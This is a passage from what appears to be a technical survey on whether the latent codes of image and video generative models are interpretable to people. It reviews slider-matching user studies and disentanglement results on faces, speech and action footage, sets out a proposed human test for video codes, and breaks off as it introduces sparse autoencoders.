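Klindt and colleagues judged SlowVAE's entries by comparing pictures, which shows what each entry does but not whether anyone else could have predicted it. A stronger test gives people a task that is hard to do without understanding the code. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces such a task. Participants get one slider for each latent variable and move the sliders until the model's output matches a target.

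### Matching a target with sliders

The program decodes two codes. One output is the target, and the other changes as the participant moves the sliders. A percentage on the screen shows how well the two outputs match. Participants had to reach 90% on simple shapes and curves and 75% on handwritten digits. They could skip to the next target after 30 seconds, or 45 for digits.

Someone who knows that one slider sets the size and another the height can solve the problem in a few moves, while someone who doesn't has to search. The program logged every movement, and Ross and colleagues used the logs to compute the share of targets people reached, how long they took, how far they moved the sliders and how much mismatch built up along the way. Participants also rated each model's difficulty from 1 to 7.

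Two of the three datasets have known factors. One is dSprites, and the other is Sinelines, which Ross and colleagues made for the study. Each Sinelines sample is a curve of 64 points that adds a wave to a straight line:

$$x_t=z_1t+z_2+z_3\sin(z_4t+z_5)$$

For both datasets, they compared a model driven by the true factors, a VAE, and a plain autoencoder, which is trained only to reconstruct its input, without a KL term. The third dataset, MNIST, contains handwritten digits and has no known factors. They compared five models on it, including a β-TCVAE that received the digit labels in training and stored the digit in a dedicated latent variable, and InfoGAN, a GAN variant meant to learn separate factors without labels.

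Ross and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The synthetic study had 90 people in six groups of 15, one for each combination of dataset and task. The tasks were the slider task and two versions of a simpler one. Each person worked with all three models. Another 105 people worked with digits, 15 for each of seven models, two of which had codes with ten entries. The table gives the results for codes with five entries.

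| Data | Model | Targets reached | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | True factors | 0.75 | 4.20 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.51 | 6.20 |
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.15 | 6.93 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 0.83 | 4.00 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.63 | 4.07 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.34 | 5.87 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE with digit labels | 0.73 | 3.40 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 5.00 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | 0.51 | 5.67 |
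| MNIST | VAE | 0.40 | 5.87 |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 0.38 | 5.60 |

The test separates the best models from the worst, but not models ranked next to each other. On digits, completion rates varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.31. With 15 people per model, the labelled β-TCVAE leads the unlabelled one by only about 1.2 standard errors, and the unlabelled one leads the VAE by about two.

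An exclusion rule probably made the hardest models look better than they were. On digits, Ross and colleagues kept only participants who had reached at least one of seven targets. That included 88% of those who used the ten-entry version of the labelled β-TCVAE, but only 42% of those who used the ten-entry autoencoder. The real gap between the two models is therefore likely to be wider than the reported 0.71 against 0.35.

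### A simpler task that favoured the wrong model

Papers usually present a latent variable as a row of pictures in which only that variable changes. Ross and colleagues based their simpler task on this convention. Participants saw one output and guessed whether a given entry of its code was low, medium or high. One version of the task also showed them example outputs for each level, and the other showed them rows of gradually changing outputs.

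This task did not reliably distinguish good models from bad ones. On dSprites, when people saw example pictures, they guessed correctly 75% of the time for the true factors and 61% for the autoencoder, where chance is 33%. On Sinelines, they did better with the autoencoder (81%) than with the true factors (65%), and also rated the autoencoder as easier.

The think-aloud sessions, where participants described what they were doing, showed why. People matched the output to the examples by eye without trying to work out what the entry meant. The autoencoder's examples within a level sometimes looked so alike that matching was trivial. The true factors include the phase of a wave, whose "low" and "high" levels were almost impossible to tell apart because a phase near 0 looks the same as one near a full cycle. The layout also affected how well people did. In the rows of dSprites pictures, people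 struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row, but were almost perfect on vertical position.

### What people understood

The two VAEs on synthetic data have the same DCI disentanglement score, 0.40, but people rated them 6.20 and 4.07 for difficulty. The data may explain part of the gap, since the autoencoder was also harder on dSprites. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the true-factor models were about equally hard on both datasets. In the Sinelines VAE, one slider controlled the slope and another the height, and a participant quickly worked both out. In the dSprites VAE, two sliders moved the shape diagonally along curved paths, which confused another participant. The DCI score does not measure whether people can easily picture the way a model mixes factors.

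Ross and colleagues also ran think-aloud sessions with ten students, who could write a name next to each control for the digits. On average, only 20% of them could name the autoencoder's entries. Everyone could name at least one entry of each β-TCVAE. For the labelled version, several people independently chose similar names, such as "Rotation" and "rotate" for one slider. Names for the unlabelled version often listed digits, such as "0-1" or "6-7", which suggests that its entries mixed writing style with the digit.

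### Searching without understanding

People might also reach the target without understanding the sliders. Some students tried this when the sliders made no sense to them, moving one at a time and watching the percentage. One said it took so little thought that you could hold a conversation while doing it. A model that can draw only a narrow range of outputs would make this kind of search easier.

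Ross and colleagues reply that the range of outputs doesn't explain the results. They estimate each model's range from how accurately it reconstructs digits it was not trained on. The labelled β-TCVAE reconstructs them more accurately than the unlabelled one, so its range should be wider, yet people did better with it. On Sinelines, people did best with the true-factor model, which can produce every curve in the data. People also improved most consistently over successive questions with the models that Ross and colleagues expected to be interpretable, as they should if they were learning what the sliders meant.

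These replies address the size of the search but not its shape. Suppose the mismatch is the squared error in a ball's brightness plus a tenth of the squared error in its size. If brightness and size each have their own slider, a person can hit the target in one pass by setting each slider in turn to where the percentage peaks. If the two sliders are rotated by 45 degrees, each pass removes only about a third of the remaining distance to the target. Blind search therefore also works better on a separated code, so a high completion rate alone could reflect separation without understanding. The names and strategies from the think-aloud sessions are better evidence of understanding, but they come from only a handful of students.

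For digits, the percentage measured the overlap of white pixels, and eight of the ten students said it didn't agree with how similar the digits looked. This problem would be worse on video, where a large unchanging background can give almost any two clips a high percentage.

The task also used only tiny pictures, short curves, and codes of five or ten entries. Ross and colleagues expect that tens or hundreds of sliders at once would overwhelm people, and suggest showing the sliders in groups.

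### Faces and more sliders

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) repeated the matching task with realistic faces from the image generator StyleGAN2. They left out the percentage because some of Ross and colleagues' participants had relied on it and ignored the sliders. Each of 138 people matched 14 faces using between one and ten sliders.

Each added slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19% and lowered people's ratings of how interpretable the individual sliders were. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five at once. In half of the tasks, each slider came with a strip of preview pictures. The previews reduced the number of actions, but Dang and colleagues found no evidence that they made people faster or more accurate. People learned to use the sliders but could not necessarily explain them, and those who suggested improvements most often asked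 for labels. Controlling a code and naming its parts are different skills, so a test should measure both.

Dang and colleagues varied the interface and kept the model fixed, as most later studies with people have done. *LatentGandr* (2026) also compares two interfaces on the matching task. In *GANravel* (2023), participants separated the directions of an image model themselves, then rated how well they had succeeded, which measures their satisfaction more than their ability to predict. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports a strong link between disentanglement and interpretability, but it used a computer simulation instead of human viewers.

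### Building in what people find simple

If people find some kinds of change easier to understand than others, developers could train models to favour those kinds. Zhu and colleagues tried this for still images, using two assumptions about what people find interpretable.

They first assume that an entry is easier to interpret if it always affects the same part of the picture, such as the upper part of a face for an entry that changes the fringe. For each entry, their generator learns a mask made of a few soft-edged rectangles, and the entry changes the picture mainly inside that mask.

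They also assume that each entry should produce a simple, recognisable change. During training, the generator draws two pictures whose codes differ in one randomly chosen entry, and a second network estimates both codes from the pictures. The loss penalises errors on the changed entry in full. For the other entries, it penalises only the error in the average of the two estimates. The loss is therefore lowest when each entry's effect is easy to recognise.

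The second idea also gives a way to choose between runs without labels. Zhu and colleagues sweep each entry through its range and add up how different neighbouring pictures look, as measured by an image-recognition network. In their example of wall and floor colours, this total reached a local minimum whenever the axes lined up with the pure colours. Across 1,800 dSprites models from Locatello and colleagues' study, its rank correlation with DCI disentanglement was 0.44, or 0.72 among models with more than four active entries. The restriction matters because a model that ignores most factors also gets a low total. For β-TCVAE runs, the total matched DCI more closely than Duan and colleagues' ranking by agreement did (0.79 against 0.55), but matched the BetaVAE score slightly worse (0.39 against 0.42).

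All of this evidence comes from automatic scores, so it does not show that people understand the resulting codes better. Zhu and colleagues' two assumptions may also fit video less well. A mask suits a blink, but not a change of lighting or a person walking across the frame. Walking also changes many pixels, yet people can easily name it.

### Studies with video

*Playable Video Generation* (2021) comes closest to a human test of a video model's latent code. Its model, CADDY, learns a small set of numbered actions from unlabelled video, and the user controls the generated video by choosing an action at each step. For the user study, the researchers took 23 starting frames from tennis matches and generated one clip per action from each frame by repeating that action. Viewers chose what the player was doing from a list: moving left, right, forward or backward, hitting the ball, staying put,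 or "other".

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. CADDY scored 0.469. Most of the disagreement came from clips where the player hit the ball while moving, so two labels were correct. A version of MoCoGAN adapted to the task scored about zero. Viewers could name the movement in its clips, choosing "other" for only 1.8% of them, but the same action number produced different movements from different starting frames. The code for Anna and Ben would fail in much the same way.

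The study tested whether people could name what they had just seen, but not whether they could predict what an action would do in a new scene. In a follow-up, *Playable Environments* (2022), the action could be inferred from the player's movement with 68.1% accuracy, up from 45.5%. However, that score is computed automatically, and the paper's user study evaluated video quality.

Researchers who describe motion codes as interpretable have usually judged the results themselves. *Latent Image Animator* (2022) names four of its learned motion directions, including head nodding and eye movement, from pictures in which one direction varies. In *LIA-X*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a penalty that makes the model use few directions per frame. They varied each active direction and concluded that almost all had "human-understandable meanings", such as opening the mouth or raising the eyebrows.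 The names are plausible, but the researchers who chose them had also built the models and picked the pictures.

Other studies with viewers measure preferences. In *ForgeWM* (2026), 41 students compared clips from three models that had received the same commands and chose the one that followed them best. This measures how well a model follows commands whose meaning everybody already knows. *Data-driven emotional body language generation for social robotics* (2022) comes closer to testing understanding, because 20 volunteers judged whether a robot's generated movements conveyed the intended emotion. But its model generates robot movements rather than video, and all 20 volunteers worked for a robotics company.

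No published study appears to have asked people to predict what the entries of a video model's code will do. One study of swapped videos suggests that such a test should not assume viewers will describe movement in physical terms. *Personality Perception in Human Videos Altered by Motion Transfer Networks* (Yurtoğlu, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) combined the appearance of one conference speaker with the movement of another. In a first study, 47 people rated the personalities of 50 speakers. A second study, with 30 people, compared the altered videos. Movement strongly affected how extraverted a speaker seemed, while appearance had more influence on how agreeable or neurotic they seemed. A viewer could reasonably name a motion entry "outgoing", and that name is useful if it predicts what the entry does to the next person.

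### A test for video

The proposed design below combines parts of these studies. It tests only whether people who have seen how an entry of the dynamic code affects some clips can predict how it will affect others.

**Showing a code that changes over time.** A dynamic code with 12 numbers per frame and ten frames would need 120 sliders. Giving each entry one slider for the whole clip reduces this to 12, which people can explore in groups of four. The slider can either shift the entry or stretch it:

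$$z'_{t,k}=z_{t,k}+a\qquad\text{or}\qquad z'_{t,k}=m_k+s\,(z_{t,k}-m_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the average of entry $k$ over the clip. If the entry represents head turning, shifting it moves the center of a man's head shake further to the left, and stretching it makes the shakes wider. The clip loops while the participant moves the slider. The slider's range should stay within values common in the training clips, because a decoder may produce odd results outside them.

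Each participant uses sliders to explore four entries on clips of several people, and names each entry in their own words. The experimenters draw the entries at random from all those that visibly change the video, so that they can't pick the best ones. The sliders are then removed. For each of 20 new clips, the participant is told which entry will change, in which direction and how far, and picks the result from four versions of the clip. One is correct, one shows the same entry moved the other way, and two show other entries moved by amounts that change the picture about as much. Chance is 25%. Participants see no percentage score during the task, and the new clips show different people in different rooms, which makes it harder to match pictures by eye, the shortcut that undermined the simpler task in Ross and colleagues' study.

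A second group gets only the names the first group wrote and answers the same questions. Their accuracy shows how much of the meaning the names convey.

Some of the clips should have a moving camera or a busy background, because a motion code trained to reconstruct video can absorb both, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out. The wording of one question in *WorldMark* (2026), which asks viewers which video shows the commanded movement with less other movement mixed in, would help detect this.

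The most informative comparison is between a trained model and the same model with its dynamic entries rotated. The experimenters rescale the entries to equal spread, apply one fixed random rotation, and undo both steps before the decoder. Both versions can generate the same clips, so any difference in people's accuracy comes from the choice of axes. This also answers the objection that some models are easier to interpret only because they can generate a narrower range of clips.

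Comparing the model with a plain VAE that has a code of the same size also shows whether the special design helped. Including a set of rendered faces with known controls for turning, tilting, blinking and speaking shows whether the test works at all. Each learned model needs several runs, say five, which the experimenters choose before anyone looks at their output.

**Number of people.** Ross and colleagues' completion rates varied between people by about 0.25. If accuracy here varies as much, detecting a difference $d$ between two versions with 80% power at the 5% level takes about

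$$n\approx\frac{16\times0.25^2}{d^2}$$

people per version. For a difference of 15 percentage points this is about 44. With 15 people per version, the smallest difference that a study would reliably detect is about 26 points. Fifty people per version, ten for each of five runs, would be reasonable. Four versions need 200 people, and testing names for the original and rotated codes needs another 100. At the £5.63 that Dang and colleagues paid for a session of about 45 minutes, this comes to about £1,700 before fees.

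The rule for excluding participants must not depend on how well they do with the model. *Learning to Animate Images from A Few Videos* (2025) describes a suitable check, which pairs each question with an easy one, such as picking a real video from a set that includes a frozen clip and one with shuffled frames, and excludes anyone who fails the easy questions. As in *ForgeWM*, participants should not know which model made a clip, and the options should be in random order.

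**Results that would count against the claim.** The experimenters should write these down before collecting data.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| People do badly even with the known controls | The test is faulty and gives no evidence about the learned code |
| The original entries are hardly easier to predict than the rotated ones | The learned axes do not help people, however good the swap scores are |
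| People predict well for some faces and fall below 25% for others | The meaning of an entry depends on who is in the clip |
| People who used the sliders do well, but people who got only the names are near 25% | People can learn the entries but not put them into words |

Scores below 25% deserve attention because guessing does not produce them. With a code like the one for Anna and Ben, someone who learned an entry on Anna's face would expect the same movement on Ben's, and would almost always choose the wrong clip if the options included that movement. Averaging over all faces would hide this, so the analysis should report accuracy for each face.

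A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that the axes are useless, because the study may have been too small. With 50 people per version, the difference between the original and rotated codes has a standard error of about five percentage points, so its 95% interval extends about ten points either way. If the observed advantage is below five points, the interval excludes an advantage of 15 points, and the claim that the axes make the code much easier to understand has failed. If it is between five and ten points, the study is inconclusive and needs more people.

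## Moving from toy clips to real footage

Five choices specify a Sprites clip, and Li and Mandt's 1,000 training and validation characters cover 77% of the 1,296 possible. Filmed faces vary in far more ways. Zisling and colleagues tested DiffSDA on collections including CelebV-HQ, which has 35,666 clips of 15,653 people, with human labels for 83 facial attributes. If the 40 appearance attributes were independent yes-or-no choices, they would allow about a trillion combinations, and the clips can show only a tiny fraction of those. The labels describe only the face, not the background or the camera.

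In *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) review a workshop on the gap between synthetic and real data. They write that the field has largely stayed with synthetic data, and attribute this to the complexity of real data and the lack of robust benchmarks and shared measures.

### What filmed footage adds

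When a collection shows few of the possible combinations, factors that usually occur together are hard to tell apart. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) argues that a real system that changes continuously may not satisfy all the assumptions of theorems like those that support CoVoGAN at once, even though each may be reasonable alone. It therefore aims to recover a block of variables together when it cannot recover them one by one. Its guarantee applies to a block that an intervention has changed, but nobody intervenes in found footage.

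Sprites characters have no background, but in real footage the background fills much of the frame. With a fixed camera, it belongs in the static code. If the camera pans, the visible part of the background changes in every frame, so the dynamic code has to encode it. The position of a head in the frame then depends on both the head and the camera, and a tight crop may show too little background to tell which one moved.

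Many datasets avoid part of this problem. Zisling and colleagues used face-cropped footage from MUG, CelebV-HQ and VoxCeleb, a collection of YouTube interviews. Cropping removes much of the background and camera movement, so good results on these clips do not show that a method can handle ordinary video.

Filmed footage also has no recorded true values, and for some details it is unclear what the true value would be. *ExpPortrait* (2026) describes a face as one static shape plus a small change of shape in each frame. The split is ill-posed, because a detail of the person's identity can go into either part. The paper therefore adopts the convention that the static shape should be the average over the video, and the changes should be as small as possible and average to zero. Under that rule, if a man smiles throughout a clip, some of the smile may end up in his static shape.

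### The failed run on talking faces

SSM-SKD had the highest average score, alone or tied, on every dataset in the multi-factor benchmark. Barami and colleagues then trained it on VoxCelebOne, a dataset of talking faces, and tried to swap only the speaker's sex between two clips. The change is partly visible, but the output is blurry and other factors, such as the background, remain entangled. They report similar limitations in all the existing methods, most of which use VAE architectures.

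Barami and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to autoencoder-type encoders and decoders, in which better separation of factors tends to mean worse reconstruction. They cite a study of β-VAE. In that model, a heavier KL term encourages separation but leaves less room in the code for detail, so the decoder outputs an average of the frames that fit the code, which looks blurry.

That mechanism does not quite fit SSM-SKD, which keeps SKD's training procedure and so has no KL term. SSM-SKD is limited instead by its single static vector, which has to hold the face, hair, clothes and room together. The swap may have added to the problem, because the benchmark's usual procedure assigns to each factor the entries that best predict its label. If men and women in the interviews tend to sit in front of different backgrounds, entries that hold the background will help to predict sex and will be swapped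 along with it.

The evidence is pictures from two clips, which the researchers judged themselves. It is enough to show that this run did not separate sex from background, but not how often the failure occurs. Barami and colleagues suggest trying diffusion models, GANs and hierarchical VAEs instead.

### DiffSDA on filmed people

Zisling and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the benchmark, tested DiffSDA on MUG, VoxCeleb, CelebV-HQ and TaiChi-HD, a set of full-body videos of people practising tai chi. For VoxCeleb, they trained on 148,642 clips of 1,211 speakers and tested on 4,874 clips of 40 other speakers, with ten frames per clip.

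The errors come from networks trained for other purposes. A network that recognises people gives the identity error, and a landmark detector gives the keypoint error. Zisling and colleagues report both errors for plain reconstructions and for swaps, which the table shows side by side. Lower is better throughout.

| Footage | Method | Identity error, reconstruction | Identity error, swap | Keypoint error, reconstruction | Keypoint error, swap |
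|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb | SPYL | 0.99 | 1.058 | 2.27 | 4.705 |
| VoxCeleb | DBSE | 1.03 | 1.026 | 2.43 | 10.96 |
| VoxCeleb | DiffSDA | 0.37 | 0.846 | 1.09 | 2.793 |
| CelebV-HQ | SPYL | 0.70 | 0.631 | 15.0 | 39.16 |
| CelebV-HQ | DBSE | 0.78 | 0.751 | 13.8 | 28.69 |
| CelebV-HQ | DiffSDA | 0.29 | 0.540 | 1.26 | 6.932 |
| TaiChi-HD | SPYL | 0.32 | 0.443 | 4.31 | 7.681 |
| TaiChi-HD | DBSE | 0.29 | 0.325 | 3.83 | 6.312 |
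| TaiChi-HD | DiffSDA | 0.001 | 0.326 | 0.10 | 2.143 |

DiffSDA has the lowest swap errors except for identity on TaiChi-HD, where it ties with DBSE. But these errors depend on picture quality as well as on how well the codes are separated. On VoxCeleb, DBSE's identity error is about the same whether it swaps codes or only reconstructs the clip. It cannot reproduce the speaker recognisably even without a swap, so its swap score is weak evidence of whether its codes are separate.

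Swapping raises DiffSDA's identity error on VoxCeleb from 0.37 to 0.846. The comparison does not include the typical distance between two different people, which is needed to judge how bad 0.846 is. The four trial versions of DiffSDA with a smaller static code give a rough guide. The version with an identity error of 0.925 kept the recognised person in 64% of swaps, and the version with 1.054 did so in 18%. The full model therefore probably keeps the person in well over half of its swaps, and SPYL and DBSE probably do so in far fewer.

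The very low reconstruction errors are also weak evidence of what the codes capture, because some of the detail in a redrawn face may come from the starting noise, which DiffSDA can recover from the clip.

These results cover only the separation of appearance from motion as a whole. They also compare against SPYL and DBSE, two methods meant for any kind of sequence. Zisling and colleagues acknowledge that animation methods, which rely on assumptions specific to video, already gave strong results on real footage, but did not include those methods in these tests.

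DiffSDA also generates clips that are much closer to real ones. Its Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real clips, was 65 on VoxCeleb, against 582 for SPYL and 1,076 for DBSE. These scores aren't evidence for any of the three claims, because a model whose codes completely mix the factors could score just as well.

Zisling and colleagues also swapped codes between datasets. They trained DiffSDA on VoxCeleb, then combined the static code from a MUG clip with the dynamic codes from a VoxCeleb clip. The output showed the MUG person with the VoxCeleb speaker's expression. It also showed the speaker's body pose, although MUG clips show only close-ups of faces. They present this as successful adaptation. It can also count as leakage, because how tightly the camera frames a person is usually constant within a clip and so belongs in the static code, but here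 it seems to have come with the motion. The framing may have carried over through the starting noise, which they take from the clip that supplies the motion. When they removed the pretrained network that compresses the frames, transfer between datasets became less stable, so some of the ability to generalise came from that network.

### Finding directions inside the codes

To go beyond two factors, Zisling and colleagues looked for directions within DiffSDA's trained codes. They drew 32,768 static codes from the model's prior and applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the codes vary most. They then moved the static code $s$ of a real clip along one of these directions, $v_i$:

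$$\bar s=\Big(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}+\alpha\,v_i\sqrt h\Big)\sigma+\mu$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the sampled codes, $h$ is the length of the static code and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. One direction made faces look more masculine or feminine. Others changed apparent age, hair colour, skin tone or the sharpness of the video. Directions in the dynamic codes turned the head, opened the mouth or eyes, or changed a calm face into a surprised one.

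The evidence is again pictures, with names that the researchers chose. It shows that people who know the model can name some directions, which gives a little support to the claim that people can understand them. It is weaker evidence that the directions match real factors. If long hair and female faces go together in the footage, the direction of greatest variation will probably combine them. If two directions vary equally, the method's choice of axes is arbitrary, because a rotated pair would fit equally well. Researchers could check whether directions mix factors by training a classifier for each of CelebV-HQ's 83 labelled attributes and counting how many attributes change with each direction.

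### Speech and other sequences

The most direct test of leakage in DiffSDA uses speech. On TIMIT, a set of recorded sentences, verifying speakers from its dynamic codes gave an equal error rate of 46.72%, close to the ideal 50%. The rate was 34.62% for DBSE and 19.20% for Li and Mandt's model. DiffSDA's static code was slightly worse than SPYL's at verifying speakers (4.43% against 3.41%). On LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, the gap between the static and dynamic error rates was 34.93 points for DiffSDA and 24.89 for SPYL.

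The speech result concerns whether the encoder separates the factors, which the swaps on video do not test. The equivalent test for video would be to train a face recogniser on the dynamic codes of VoxCeleb clips. The speech result may not carry over, because DiffSDA used 12 numbers per frame for VoxCeleb but only four for TIMIT.

DiffSDA's codes for hospital records were also useful for predicting deaths, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.50, against 0.47 for DBSE. The static code alone identified the type of intensive care unit 64.6% of the time, against 56.9% for DBSE. These scores show that the codes are informative, but a code that mixes factors can be informative too.

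### DiViD's leakage scores

Gheisari and Genovesio tested both standards on MHAD. On swaps, DiViD's joint score was 30.2%, against 16.8% for SPYL, the next best. Every swap percentage they report is a multiple of 1/202, which suggests that the test had 202 swaps. If so, the standard error of the 30.2% is about three points, and DiViD's lead over the earlier methods is unlikely to be due to chance in which clips were tested.

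The same test is less conclusive about the design. Replacing cross-attention with a simpler way of feeding the codes to the denoiser lowered the joint score to 23.8%, and a different noise schedule lowered it to 22.3%. Both drops are less than twice their standard errors. Replacing the transformer in the encoder with a recurrent network lowered the joint score to 1.0%, but this may be due more to the training settings than to a weakness of recurrent networks, which many earlier models used.

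To evaluate the encoder, Gheisari and Genovesio trained one small classifier to recognise the action from the static code and another to recognise the person from the dynamic codes. Their leakage score is the average of the two accuracies.

| Method | Average leakage | Lowest value either accuracy can have |
|---|---|---|
| SPYL | 99.47% | 98.9% |
| DBSE | 84.54% | 69.1% |
| DiViD | 70.07% | 40.1% |

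The last column follows from the average, since neither accuracy can exceed 100%. With eight people and 27 actions, guessing would give an average of about 8%. DiViD leaks least, but its codes are still far from separate by this standard. A classifier could either recognise the action from a static code, which comes from a single frame, at least 40% of the time, or recognise the person from the dynamic codes even more often.

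The right person appeared in 98.5% of DiViD's swaps. If the dynamic codes identify the person in their source clip, the decoder mostly ignores that information. Reporting only the swaps would make the codes look much better disentangled than they are.

A pretrained classifier judged the swaps, and the evidence concerns only whether the factors are separated. MHAD is also an easy kind of real footage because it all comes from one type of camera. For MEAD, which has 30 people showing eight expressions, Gheisari and Genovesio show a picture of one swap.

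### What CoVoGAN's second version added

In their 2025 preprint, Shen and colleagues measured only CoVoGAN's realism and speed. It had the lowest FVD of the five GANs they compared on faces, skies and camera movements through houses. Their evidence that it separated latent factors came from pictures. When they changed the same motion entry by the same amount in three generated clips, the heads turned in similar ways, whereas two earlier GANs distorted the picture or moved different people differently. They then changed one entry for blinking and another for head shaking in two clips. They chose and named the entries and judged the results themselves.

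The ICLR 2026 version adds a quantitative comparison. Shen and colleagues generated FaceForensics-style clips and measured eye size, mouth size, head position and head angle with Dlib, a library that finds facial landmarks. They then compared these measurements with the codes. They used the motion codes for StyleGAN-V and MoStGAN-V, two earlier video GANs. The diffusion models LVDM and Latte have no compact code, so the researchers reduced their internal representations to 128 numbers.

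| Model | MCC | SAP | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVoGAN | 33.78% | 8.48% | 17.37% |
| StyleGAN-V | 29.00% | 4.25% | 7.66% |
| MoStGAN-V | 27.95% | 5.90% | 13.48% |
| LVDM | 21.60% | 0.72% | 7.25% |
| Latte | 20.87% | 0.75% | 7.44% |
| CoVoGAN without its flow | 8.22% | 0.55% | 10.24% |

These scores come from a landmark detector and bear on the claim of match. CoVoGAN leads on all three, and the last row suggests that the flow, which keeps the motion entries independent given the past, matters a great deal. But the scores are low in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.34 between an entry and a head angle means that the entry accounts for about 11% of the variation in the angle. If Shen and colleagues used the standard formula for modularity, 17% means that an entry carries roughly nine-tenths as much information about the other factors as about its best one. That does not fit their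 statement that each entry corresponds to a specific motion attribute.

The labels may explain part of this. People differ in eye size, and a dynamic code that rightly leaves out identity cannot predict those differences. Subtracting each clip's average from its labels would remove them.

In another new test, Shen and colleagues measured separation by replacing only the content code of a clip and recording how far the facial keypoints moved. The distance was 6.45 for CoVoGAN, 15.86 for MoStGAN-V and 19.53 for StyleGAN-V. Some movement is unavoidable because a new face has a new shape.

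The added experiments also show that the model does worse as the footage becomes more varied. On UCF-101, which covers 101 kinds of human action, Shen and colleagues gave the model the action labels and used a classifier to check whether the generated clips showed the right action. With three actions, the classifier agreed 64% of the time and the FVD was 178. With 20, agreement fell to 10%, where chance is 5%, and the FVD rose to 790. With all 101, the FVD was 1,051. They list open-domain footage among the problems left for future work.

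They also attached the component behind CoVoGAN's motion codes to Wan, a large text-to-video model, through cross-attention. They acknowledge that this does not fully follow their theory. The new version's clips matched their text prompts slightly better than the original's. But they had also fine-tuned it on extra video, so the improvement may come from that training.

### More than two factors

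Models that start from large pretrained networks handle varied footage more easily. *DisMo* (2025) learns a motion code from open-world videos. Its encoder builds on a pretrained image model, and its generator is adapted from a pretrained diffusion model. Training ran for 530,000 steps of 32 clips each, or about 17 million clips counting repeats. The paper tests the code by transferring motion between videos and by recognising actions, so the evidence is about how well the code separates motion from appearance.

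Models that separate three factors usually rely on their designers to choose them. *DeX-Portrait* (2025) has separate encoders for appearance, head pose and expression. The pose code is a transformation with only six numbers, for rotation, position and scale, so it can hold little information about expression. During training, the pose encoder receives faces with the eyes and mouth covered, and the expression encoder receives faces rotated or filmed from another angle. Each encoder learns to ignore the factor the other should encode. The designers must know beforehand that pose and expression are the factors to separate, and the method needs a landmark detector to find the eyes and mouth. A driving model in Chen and colleagues' review likewise separates scene, weather and speed by encoding labels for them.

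*DiLA* (2026) divides video differently, into content and structure. Combining the content of one clip with the structure of another produces a video with the colours, textures and landmarks of the first and the spatial layout of the second. The structure code therefore holds a room's layout as well as the motion, although the layout never changes within the clip. The paper also includes a simple control that could be used on other models, which freezes the structure code at its first value and lets the content code change as usual. The resulting video is completely still, which is good evidence that the decoder gets no movement from the content code. The control does not test whether the structure code contains content information.

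### Camera movement and object movement

CoVoGAN can move the camera through the houses in RealEstate, but nothing else in those scenes moves. Separating camera motion from object motion is harder, and several models from 2026 attempt it with different amounts of help.

*MoRight* (2026) uses pairs of training videos. One shows objects moving in front of a fixed camera, and the other shows the same movement with the camera moving too. The model generates both versions together, using information from each to generate the other. Users specify the object movement as a fixed camera would see it and choose the camera path separately. Because the meanings of these controls are set in advance, *MoRight* doesn't test whether the factors can be discovered from unlabelled footage.

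*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) separates the scene, the system's own movement (ego) and the movement of another agent (exo). An encoder $S$ extracts the scene code $c$ from the visual features $h$. The model subtracts what that code explains and derives the two motion codes from the remainder:

$$c=S(h),\qquad r=h-D_s(c),\qquad z^{E}=E_E(r),\qquad z^{X}=E_X(r)$$

The subtraction resembles DBSE's and, like it, cannot separate one movement from another. The separation comes from counterfactual examples, in which one agent's trajectory stays the same while the other's changes. Labels for state, displacement and action keep each code informative. Counterfactual examples are easy to make in a simulator and rare in existing footage, although the trained model needs only a single observation to compute its codes.

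*Future Dynamic 3D Reconstruction* (2026) separately predicts the camera's movement and the scene's future depth in driving footage from Waymo. Its camera predictions are about as accurate in scenes with moving objects as in still ones, with trajectory errors two seconds ahead of 0.51 and 0.59, respectively. The predicted depth also changes much less in static regions than in moving ones. These results bear on match, at least for the camera, because its predicted path was compared with reference measurements.

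The Structured Dynamics Model, from *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026), comes closest to learning the split without labels. It predicts the features of future frames, using one part of its code for the dominant source of change and another for the rest. The paper evaluates the model with probes, which are small predictors trained on the codes. On several probes it compares favourably with VGGT, a model trained with much stronger supervision. A successful probe shows that one part of the code contains the information being predicted, but not that the other part lacks it.

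The dominant source of change in a clip can be either the camera or an object. A panning camera changes almost every pixel, so it will usually be the dominant source. But if the camera stands still while a bus crosses the frame, the same part of the code may describe the bus. The meaning of that part would then depend on the clip, just as the meaning of the motion entries for Anna and Ben depends on the person. ProbeMotion, the paper's test set, includes clips with only camera movement and clips with only object movement. Training a probe on one kind and testing it on the other would show whether this happens.

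## Extracting features from a video model that was not built to separate them

Most large video generators have no static code to swap. Researchers can still look for separate factors without changing the model by studying its activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and output. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they have so far used mostly on language models.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

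A video transformer cuts a clip into patches, each covering a small square of one or two frames, and every layer computes a vector for each patch. An SAE learns to rebuild such a vector $h$ from a few directions in a long list, its dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the model and its training loss as

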